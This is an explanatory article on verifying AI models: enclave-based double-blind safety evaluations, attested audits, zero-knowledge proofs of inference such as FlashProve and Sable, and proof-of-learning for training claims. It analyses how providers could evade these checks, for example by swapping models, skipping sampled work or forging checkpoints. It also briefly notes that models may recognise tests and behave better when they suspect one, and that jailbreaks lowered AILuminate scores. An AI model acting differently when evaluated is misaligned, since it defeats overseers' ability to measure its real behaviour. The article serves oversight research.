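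The solution relies on secret code being made up of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not themselves secret. Each side may black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The enclave runs the test only after a tool inside it has checked the hidden parts against the list and both sides have approved the parts they can see. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages these steps.

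OpenMined first tried this arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. They used GPT-2, which anyone can download, as the model and five rows of a public biology dataset as the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but neither side had anything to lose if they failed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

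The trial that used real secrets became public on 27 August 2026. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own prompts to try to make the model produce harmful content relevant to Singapore.

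The model's weights and AVERI's prompts went into an enclave on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, which MINT Research describes as qualitative with some small-scale numbers. None of the participants published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could run on a commercial model but not how safe the model was.

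Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power, which suggests that a regulator should allow time for the agreements and review even when the hardware is ready.

### Google as developer, host and verifier

The security argument for enclaves assumes that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer will not conspire against the customer. In the Gemini trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which announced the trial, stated that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which Isaac and Messing also co-wrote, lists three departures from the design that make this statement too strong.

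Some of the Google code that ran in the same enclave as the decrypted prompts remained secret and used operations that were not on the approved list. Replacing those operations with open-source equivalents would have been too much work for the project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted".

Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build needs a private signing key as an input, so outsiders can't reproduce a build to confirm that its measurement matches the source.

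Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The design calls for each participant to check the manufacturer's signature directly. If an evaluator accepts Google's verification instead, Google could deceive them without help from Intel or Nvidia.

Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement still protects well against the more likely problem of prompts leaking by accident into Google's training data, and against a curious employee. It gives much less protection to a regulator who thinks the company itself might cheat.

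An evaluator would also have had to take Google's word that the weights in the enclave were the same as those behind its public service, because Trask and colleagues do not describe any comparison between the two.

The participants have answered some of these concerns. According to the technical report, AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code, and future work will revisit the weaknesses. Asked on X whether DeepMind had paid for the audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for it. MINT Research notes that AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. Brundage suggested that the industry could pool funding for audits, or that companies could pay for auditors but not choose them.

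His reply addresses payment but not who controlled the evidence. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also works at OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding. These ties are public, and the report describes its gaps openly, but a hostile party would want someone less closely connected to repeat the work.

### Access to the model's internals

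The Gemini trial tested only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to look inside a model to assess some risks, and developers resist this because internal data can help a competitor copy the model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Farrell worked, has since designed a way to provide such access. Tinfoil supplied the enclaves for a trial.

The auditor's software runs inside the enclave, alongside the weights. It can record the model's activations, alter them to see how the answers change, track which parts of the model handle each token, and measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The design restricts and monitors everything the auditor takes out of the enclave. Otherwise, the auditor might export enough activations to reconstruct the model, and the enclave would be little use to the developer.

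The trial used GLM-5.1 and vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that turning on the enclave's protection made the work 33–38% slower. Their breakdown gives 33% for GLM-5.1, and the higher figure seems to come from a second, unnamed model.

This is several times the usual overhead because the auditor's tool makes the processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and generating a token takes hundreds of them. Serving software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool turns the recording off because the replay would skip the code that copies out the activations. The overhead of encrypting the processor's traffic with the GPU then adds up over the separate instructions.

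The percentages compare the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one, so they leave out the time lost by turning off the recording, which slows a job even without an enclave. For the second model, a job took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software and no enclave, 1.567 seconds with the auditor's tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. An auditor would wait almost five times as long as an ordinary user, and most of the delay comes from the tool rather than the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that the tool could keep the recording for the layers it is not examining, which would recover some of the time.

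They also write that auditors would know they were testing the correct weights. Attestation can show which weights the developer loaded, but the auditor also needs to know that these match the model they came to examine. This was easy to check for GLM-5.1 because anyone can download it and compute its hash. Because the model's weights are public, the trial does not show whether a company with secret weights would accept the design.

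### Tying a test result to the answers customers get

*Attestable Audits* addresses whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed a protocol with an optional preparation step, followed by an audit and a service for users.

In the preparation step, an enclave shrinks the model by quantisation and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and smaller versions. This helps when the original does not fit in the enclave. For the audit, the developer sends encrypted weights and the auditor sends an encrypted test to another enclave, which runs the test and signs a record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the result. The record goes into a transparency log.

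When a user later sends a question, the enclave serving the model fetches the audit record and compares the model's hash with the one in the record. If they differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed record that covers the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer could show that record to a regulator as evidence of a flaw in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit.

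One prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on a CPU with its weights reduced to four bits each.

| | Enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
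| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave barely affected the scores. With 500 questions, chance could easily produce the gap between 51.4% and 52.6%. The drop from 58.9% came mainly from the smaller weights and a shorter text limit. According to the figures in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

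The preparation step weakens the link between the audit and the product because it lets a developer rely on an audit of the smaller model while serving the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the smaller model as a valid approximation. The signature proves that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike, and the two models gave noticeably different results in their experiment.

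Without something like the protocol's last step, an attested test can soon stop applying to what customers use. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, so the model was more than a year old at the time of the August trial. Google had already published test results for a newer model in the line five months before the trial. Those results, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), came from a "preview" version, so a customer would still need evidence that the final version was the same.

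### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute already relies on attestation in everyday use. An iPhone encrypts a request with a server's key only after finding that server's signed measurement in Apple's public log. To spy on one user with special software, Apple would have to list that software publicly, or the user's phone would not connect.

Apple promised in 2024 to publish the software image of every release for researchers to inspect, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. Schnabl and colleagues liken this to their own system, in which anyone can rebuild the software. The comparison overstates what Apple offers, because researchers cannot rebuild an image from only some of its source code. Apple also said that an outside observer would monitor its inspection of the server hardware before the servers went into use.

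The user still has to trust Apple for nearly everything else. Apple designs the chip that signs the measurement, issues the chip's certificate, writes the server's software and makes the phone that checks the result. The system is also designed to keep requests private, so a regulator who wanted to know how well a model had done on a safety test would need other evidence.

Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, added memory that persists between sessions in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents this memory as a way to protect users' data across devices. The Cambridge prototype starts every session with empty memory, so that nothing from one user's conversation can reach another's. When a service keeps data between sessions, a checker has to examine its storage and keys as well as its running software.

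### Who must still be trusted

| System | Whom a checker must trust |
|---|---|
| 2024 test with GPT-2 | AMD and Nvidia for the chips and their keys; Microsoft, as host, not to conspire with them; OpenMined's software |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google for the uninspected code, the operating system and the attestation service; Intel and Nvidia; OpenMined's software; AVERI for the grading |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil | Nvidia and the processor's maker; Tinfoil's software; the controls on what the auditor takes out |
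| *Attestable Audits* prototype | Amazon, which both designs the enclave hardware and runs the cloud; the auditor and regulator who agreed on the test |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple for the chips, certificates, servers and phones |

Every row includes at least one chip designer. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign a report for software that never ran. The lowest layers of firmware are also secret, so checkers cannot rebuild them.

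Trask and colleagues explain that the chip's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a server cannot pass off an old version as a new one, and a checker can refuse versions with known flaws. They add that everyone with the same hardware gets the same firmware, which prevents a cloud company from giving one customer a special version. These safeguards address distrust of the cloud company well, but they do less for a government that distrusts the manufacturer, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes work towards open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily.

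Intel's standard attestation reports use P-256 signatures, one of the schemes that Valsorda suspects are broken or badly weakened. If he is right, a forger might not need a genuine chip to fake a report. AMD's reports use a longer key.

Current enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically handle the machine, and Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not designed to resist such attacks. If the developer whose claims are being checked owns the data centre, it has that physical access.

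Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can later decide which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the model's weights and the test at greater risk, because one compromised enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, leaving no trustworthy result, is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000. The chance that at least one leaks the secrets is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. A regulator would probably accept the higher risk of a leak, but a developer worried about its weights would not.

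### A secret test can still be a poor test

Isaac and colleagues compare a model that has seen the test questions to a student who peeked at an exam. Trask and colleagues cite research in which this kind of contamination inflated scores more in larger models. But a test can still measure the wrong things even if its questions are kept secret.

Results on AILuminate show how much a safety score depends on the prompts used. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on it under normal use, but every model in the comparison did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A test made up of ordinary prompts would have missed this, even if the prompts had been kept perfectly secret. Only 1.78% of the toxicity benchmark in *Attestable Audits* consists of jailbreak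 attempts, or about nine prompts in a typical sample of 500. The attested toxicity rate of 2.4% is therefore little evidence of how the model responds to jailbreaks.

Models may also recognise a test they have never seen. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned more often than earlier models did that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, hiding the questions beforehand does not prevent this, because the model has to read them to answer them.

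Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. MLCommons withheld the reserve prompts even from most members of the working groups that had defined the hazards. Researchers who study public benchmarks can point out ambiguous questions or grading mistakes, but here only a few people at the organisations involved could do so. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the broader problem of making sure outside evaluators' access leads to useful results.

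A developer may also choose which results to publish. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and according to Trask and colleagues it published the score of the best one. Even if an enclave had attested to all 27 scores, Meta could still have chosen to publish only the highest.

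## Proving which model produced an answer

An enclave can show which software is running, but only to a checker who trusts the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no trusted chip. The provider sends a file along with the answer, and anyone can run a program on that file to confirm that a particular set of secret weights turns the input into that answer. But producing the file takes far more computing than producing the answer.

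*AViD Workshop 2026* describes a meeting where participants gave a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running. A customer could use such a proof to check whether outside evaluators tested the version they are using. Developers also have reason to want it, because it would expose tampering by an employee or intruder with a model on the company's servers.

### From weights to equations

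A proof takes five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on an input and saves the trace, which is every number the model computes along the way.
3. It writes down the equations that the numbers in a correct trace must satisfy.
4. It produces a proof that the trace satisfies all of them with the committed weights.
5. The checker gives the commitment, the input, the output and the proof to a program called a verifier, which accepts or rejects.

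Most of the equations are simple. If part of a model multiplies the inputs 3 and 4 by the weights 2 and 5 and adds the results, its output z must satisfy z = 2 × 3 + 5 × 4. But there are many of them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace of a 32-billion-weight model processing 16,384 tokens. Checking each equation separately would take as long as running the model and would reveal the weights.

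Many systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list among the main building blocks of these proofs. It lets a checker test a claim about a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider has committed to four secret numbers and claims that they total 17. The numbers sit in a square, with 3 and 5 in row 0, and 2 and 7 in row 1. One formula gives the right number at each corner:

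f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy.

The formula also has values outside the square, and the checker uses those to catch lies:

- The provider states the row totals, 8 and 9. The checker confirms that 8 + 9 = 17. The straight line through the two totals is 8 + x.
- The checker picks a random x, say 10. The line gives 18, so the provider now has to show that "row 10" totals 18.
- The provider states the first two entries of row 10, which are −7 and 25. The checker confirms that they total 18. The line through them is −7 + 32y.
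- The checker picks a random y, say 4, and the line gives 121. The provider opens its commitment at that single point, and f(10, 4) is indeed 121.

A provider that claimed a total of 18 would have to misstate a row, for example by giving 8 and 10. Its line would then be 8 + 2x, which gives 28 at x = 10 instead of the correct 18. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the checker misses the lie in this round only if it picks that point. Sable picks from about 2<sup>124</sup> numbers. Doubling the number of terms adds one round, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In a real proof, the terms are products of weights and activations and the lines become curves, but the same argument applies.

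Some steps in a model are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these steps, the system uses a table of all valid input–output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair in its trace appears in the table.

These systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, much as hours wrap round at 12, so a false equation can look true after wrapping. Sable prevents this by also proving that every number is too small to wrap.

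In practice, the provider hashes everything it has committed to so far to get the numbers that a checker would otherwise pick. It can't do this until it has fixed its answers. The finished proof is then a file that a court could check years later without the provider's help. However, the provider can change something trivial and hash again to try for more favorable numbers, so designers have to allow for a vast number of attempts. A system is sound if a false statement still has only a negligible chance of passing. To make the proof zero-knowledge as well, the provider uses random numbers to mask the values it opens.

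### What proofs have cost

Xia and colleagues explain why proving takes so much longer than running the model. AI chips are fastest at rough arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider must also encode and commit to every intermediate value, which can take far more memory than the model.

Early systems proved the outputs of small image classifiers. In 2024, zkLLM extended this to language models with 13 billion weights, taking 803 seconds to prove that such a model had processed 2,048 tokens. In 2025, zkGPT proved an output of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds without a GPU. Each proof covered a single pass through the model, which yields one new token.

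*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first complete system that proves every token of a reply. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3 (270 million weights). Both models are tiny by current standards. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

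In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable (not the Cambridge project *Attestable Audits*) announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved a problem considered impossible. It reported 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B with a 16,000-token input, or about five minutes for the whole input. It also reported that its proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes and took less than a second to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable did not name its proof system or publish what outsiders would need to repeat its benchmarks. The numbers may be right, but a hostile checker can't use a proof whose method is secret.

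The largest model with a published proof is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An open-source system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and the proof was 93.6 gigabytes. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, does the same kind of job in seconds.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
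| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 2.9 | Processor without a GPU |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 0.02 | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 to 77 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 | One H100 GPU |

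The rows differ in hardware, security level and what the proof covers, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. But proving has become faster overall. FlashProve processes over 40 times as many tokens a second as zkLLM did, on a model that uses slightly more weights per token.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve as a research prototype. A team at Anthropic built it with researchers from several other institutions, including MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, and anyone can download the code. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

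The provider first spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once, then an 18.78-megabyte proof for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The checker needs no GPU and never sees the weights.

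Maverick's weights don't fit on one H100, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and feeds them to the GPU in pieces. In each mixture-of-experts layer, Maverick uses one of 128 groups of weights for each token, plus one group that all tokens share. The proof covers only the groups used, and it also shows that the model picked the right group without revealing which. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) notes in its summary of the technical report that the model's design stays public.

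The time for one request depends on whether the provider proves it alone. A single request runs at 17.6 tokens a second, so 1,024 tokens take

1,024 / 17.6 ≈ 58 seconds.

Proving 24 requests together is more efficient because they share some of the work. The batch contains 24 × 1,024 = 24,576 tokens and takes about 223 seconds, which gives the headline speed of 110 tokens a second. Each request uses about 9.3 seconds of GPU time. A batch of 64 was slightly faster, at 123 tokens a second, but Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that that setting is listed as unreliable in the project's guide for GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

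Anthropic reports that proving a request took about 72 times the GPU time of serving it normally in the main comparison, and 94 times at the heaviest load. At the lower ratio, a request that normally takes 0.13 seconds of GPU time takes 9.3 seconds to prove. The baseline is prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text all at once. Writing a reply token by token is slower, so the ratio would be lower for a service that mostly writes long answers.

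Proofs take so much GPU time that a provider would not prove every reply. FlashProve produces proofs after the customer has received the reply, so a regulator could pick 1% of past requests at random and demand proofs only for those. That would add about 70–95% to the GPU time the provider spends on prefill. A litigant with one disputed answer would need only one proof. The delay matters more if somebody has tampered with a server, because the customer may act on a malicious reply before the proof fails.

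### How much of the reply a proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered one output token and showed that the committed model scored it higher than any other possible next token. Nearly all of the 110 tokens a second are therefore input tokens. One GPU proved about one output token every nine seconds.

孙 also describes a test that checked every token in stored replies. It took no measurably longer and covered 39.1 reply tokens a second, or roughly 360 per request. However, Solberg reports that this mode applies a looser rule than requiring each token to have the highest score. A customer can therefore have strict proof of one token or weaker proof of the whole reply. Strict proof of a 360-token reply would need 360 separate proofs and nearly an hour of GPU time.

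FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make among high-scoring tokens. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is valid for the shorter reply. Solberg makes these points while presenting a competing system, but 孙's account of the main test agrees about the single token.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop. The customer contributes to the random seed, so the provider can't choose one that suits it. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents in rented GPU time and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

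Proving one token is enough for some purposes, such as a multiple-choice test, where each answer is a single letter. FlashProve could prove a model's answers to 1,000 short questions in about 2.6 hours on one H100, and an opponent could check them all in under six hours on one processor thread. If the provider later proved its answers to customers against the same commitment, everyone could see that those answers came from the tested model and not a substitute.

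### What the machine-checked proofs guarantee

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security claims in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. Lean confirmed three properties of the protocol: an honest provider's proof passes, a false statement has a negligible chance of passing, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

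These theorems are about a protocol written in Lean, but providers and customers run other programs. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one has only been tested, and it agreed with the slow one on every test proof.

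The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee, but this is less of a problem for a checker because the verifier should reject what the program produces if it has a bug. The developer bears more of the risk, because a bug could leak the weights. In a serious dispute, a checker could use the fast verifier for most proofs and run the contested ones through the Lean verifier too.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but people still have to read the statement and judge whether it means what its title suggests. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and that nobody has yet run those tests systematically on many recent results. Anthropic supplies a tool for browsing FlashProve's statements. A regulator should have its own expert use it, because a valid theorem about the wrong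 protocol would offer no protection.

FlashProve relies on hash functions instead of the elliptic curves that zkLLM uses, so Anthropic expects the proofs to withstand quantum computers, which is another advantage for long-lived records. A developer would still need a secure signature to show that it published the commitment.

### Checking a random sample

Proofs take less work if they cover only parts of the computation, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a simple version. The provider puts every activation into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The checker picks a number at random from the model's output and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. If the arithmetic is right, the checker picks one of those activations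 and repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the input.

The path has to run through the whole model. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, the discrepancies appeared mostly in the later layers, so checks at random places could easily miss them. Following a path also ties the output to the input, which the provider can't change.

Producing a proof this way takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a model that behaved very differently from the right one, and several deliberate attempts to forge a trace failed. These results cover only the attacks tried, whereas a full proof rules out every attack under its mathematical assumptions. The test is also guaranteed to catch only models that behave substantially differently, so a lightly quantised copy might pass. Because the provider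 reveals real weights and activations, the method as tested is unsuitable for a secret model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes sampling further and tries to keep the model secret. Despite the name, it comes from an independent researcher, not from Anthropic. Song objects that FlashProve proves a whole-number imitation of a model, while companies serve floating-point versions. In Song's design, the provider serves customers as usual and records numbers along the way, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the work are correct to within the rounding error of each operation.

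Song's default setting is meant to catch any response in which at least half the work, weighted by cost, is bad. If a fraction σ is bad, the chance that k random samples all miss it is (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, that is 2<sup>−105</sup>. Ten samples would already bring the chance below one in a thousand, but the provider picks the samples by hashing its own records and can keep retrying. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, about 18 billion billion, over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

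2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>,

or half the limit of 2<sup>−40</sup> that Song set, which is about one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools of work, so a response needs 315 in all. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving cost. If an outsider supplies the random seed, the provider has fewer chances to retry, and 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee.

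There is no guarantee below the threshold. Song writes that a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, in every response and still pass. But the sampling formula implies that a response with 49% bad work would pass 105 samples with a probability of only about 2<sup>−102</sup>. The probability rises to about one in 64,000 with 10% bad work, which a provider could overcome by retrying, and to about a third with 1%.

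A single word might matter to a litigant, but if a provider changed one token in a 200-token answer, 105 random draws would miss it about 59% of the time. Song lists such small tampering among the things the system does not try to prevent. Sampling works much better against a provider that tries to save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, because nearly all of the work is then bad.

Song labels each claim as measured, estimated, proved, assumed or still open, which makes the evidence unusually easy to sort.

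| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Honest work on five models never failed in about 3.8 million checks | Measured |
| Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B with 153 samples takes 450 seconds of GPU time | Measured |
| One type of check on Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 1.49 seconds to prove | Measured, with the sampled weights public |
| Quantising every matrix multiplication makes 68% of the work bad, or all of it under a stricter way of counting | Measured |
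| A provider could save 34–55% of the computing on long inputs by dropping the least important links between tokens | Measured upper limit on Qwen3-4B; 19–37% if the system records one more value |
| A cheat designed around the checks could skip about 70% of the work on the input while only about 4% counted as bad | Estimated; Song leaves it out of scope |
| The newest version of the prover reveals nothing about the secret data | Open |

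No full test has yet shown that sampling takes less computation for a secret model. Song's system needed 450 seconds for Qwen3-0.6B, while FlashProve uses about nine seconds of GPU time per request on a model more than 600 times the size. However, the two systems ran on different hardware, and Song's proves more about each response.

Song's target is that an honest provider should fail to produce a proof no more than about once in a million responses. With 315 checks per response, each check could fail only about once in 330 million. The false-alarm test found no failures in 3.8 million checks, which is consistent with that rate but far from enough to establish it. Song also offers a mathematical argument that honest work always passes, provided that the GPU software stays within its declared rounding limits.

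### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable each prove a whole-number version of a model, which sometimes gives different answers from the original. FlashProve's top choice of token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. These differences may have little effect on quality, since Sable's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But one different token can change everything after it, so a provider that serves the original model can't always prove the answer a customer received. It would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser rule, which would leave room for manipulation.

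Failures to produce a proof can also reveal secrets. Whether the two versions agree depends on the model's hidden activations, so Song argues that someone who sent enough requests could learn about those activations by tracking which requests produced no proof.

These systems can also handle only a limited length of text. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens, less than two pages, and Sable and Attestable handle about 16,000. Google lists a limit of 256,000 tokens for Gemma 4 31B itself. The transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were often millions of tokens long, so none of these systems could have proved such a run in a single piece.

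The verifier also needs the exact input, including any hidden instructions. With FlashProve, the provider would have to reveal those instructions to anyone who checks the proof. Song's design commits to them instead, which stops the provider from changing them unnoticed but doesn't reveal their contents. It also doesn't establish whether the results of outside tools are true, or cover the work of separate models that filter or summarise the output. If an agent searches the web, a proof could cover how the model responded to the search results but not whether the provider altered them before the model received them.

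A proof shows that the provider has a correct computation leading from the input to the output, but not when or on which machine it ran. Anthropic suggests that a company could use proofs to show regulators that its chips were serving customers, but 孙 notes that the company could be training another model at the same time.

A proof also doesn't show whether an answer is true or whether the model is safe. If a model invents a court case, the proof that it produced that answer will still be valid, and a provider can commit to a dangerous model as easily as to a harmless one.

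## Checking claims about how a model was trained

A proof about one answer covers a single pass through a fixed set of weights. Training changes those weights many thousands of times, and the final weights contain no record of the steps. Many different training runs could also produce the same weights. Two sides can therefore agree on which model is in dispute and still disagree about how it was trained.

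Suppose a novelist says that a company trained a model on her book, and the company denies it. To confirm the denial, an outsider must account for everything the model learned from, because one book makes up very little of a training run. In one experiment described below, a single training step used 491,520 tokens, roughly the length of four novels.

A regulator may want to know whether a training run stayed under a compute limit. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and relies on developers to report how many they used. Every training step adds to the total, so verifying only some of the steps gives a minimum for the whole run.

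A developer may also claim that it followed a stated safety procedure, such as filtering weapons material out of the data and then training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The checker has to establish what happened and in what order. Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, so some of the training data is created only during training.

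### Saving checkpoints and repeating part of the run

Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using these copies as evidence. The developer keeps the checkpoints, a list of the data used between them, and the training settings. Each training step follows the rule

W<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i−1</sub> − η × g<sub>i−1</sub>,

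where W stands for the weights, g is the gradient (the direction of change that would increase the model's error fastest) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that lead to the next, and compares the result with the developer's version. Rounding varies between machines, so the checker accepts any difference below a chosen limit.

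Jia and colleagues designed their check for disputes over stolen models, in which a thief and the owner both claim to have trained the model. Only the owner should have a training history that passes the check. Their analysis suggested that a thief would need at least as much computing to fake such a history as to train the model honestly.

Another group soon published a counterexample. All seven original authors then joined a follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which found that the counterexample worked only when the checker chose weak settings. The follow-up also presented new forgeries that passed under many settings and took much less computing than earlier ones. Part of the problem was the tolerance for rounding, since nobody has a precise model of how much honest runs should differ. Checking only some of the steps,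 chosen by a known rule, also gave forgers too much influence over what the checker saw. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

A developer hiding illegal data is a more dangerous opponent than a model thief. The thief wants to avoid the expense of training, so a forgery that takes more computing than training is no threat, but a developer facing a large fine might pay for one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore defines a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery.

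They made it harder to find an innocent dataset that fits a finished model. The developer hashes every item d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub> in the dataset, and then hashes the results together with a random number r to get a seed:

s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>), H(d<sub>2</sub>), …, H(d<sub>n</sub>), r).

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both, so the developer cannot quietly remove a document and keep the rest of the training history.

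They also found a cheap way to spot invented checkpoints. A model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. If L(d, W) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on a passage d, its memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − L(d, W).

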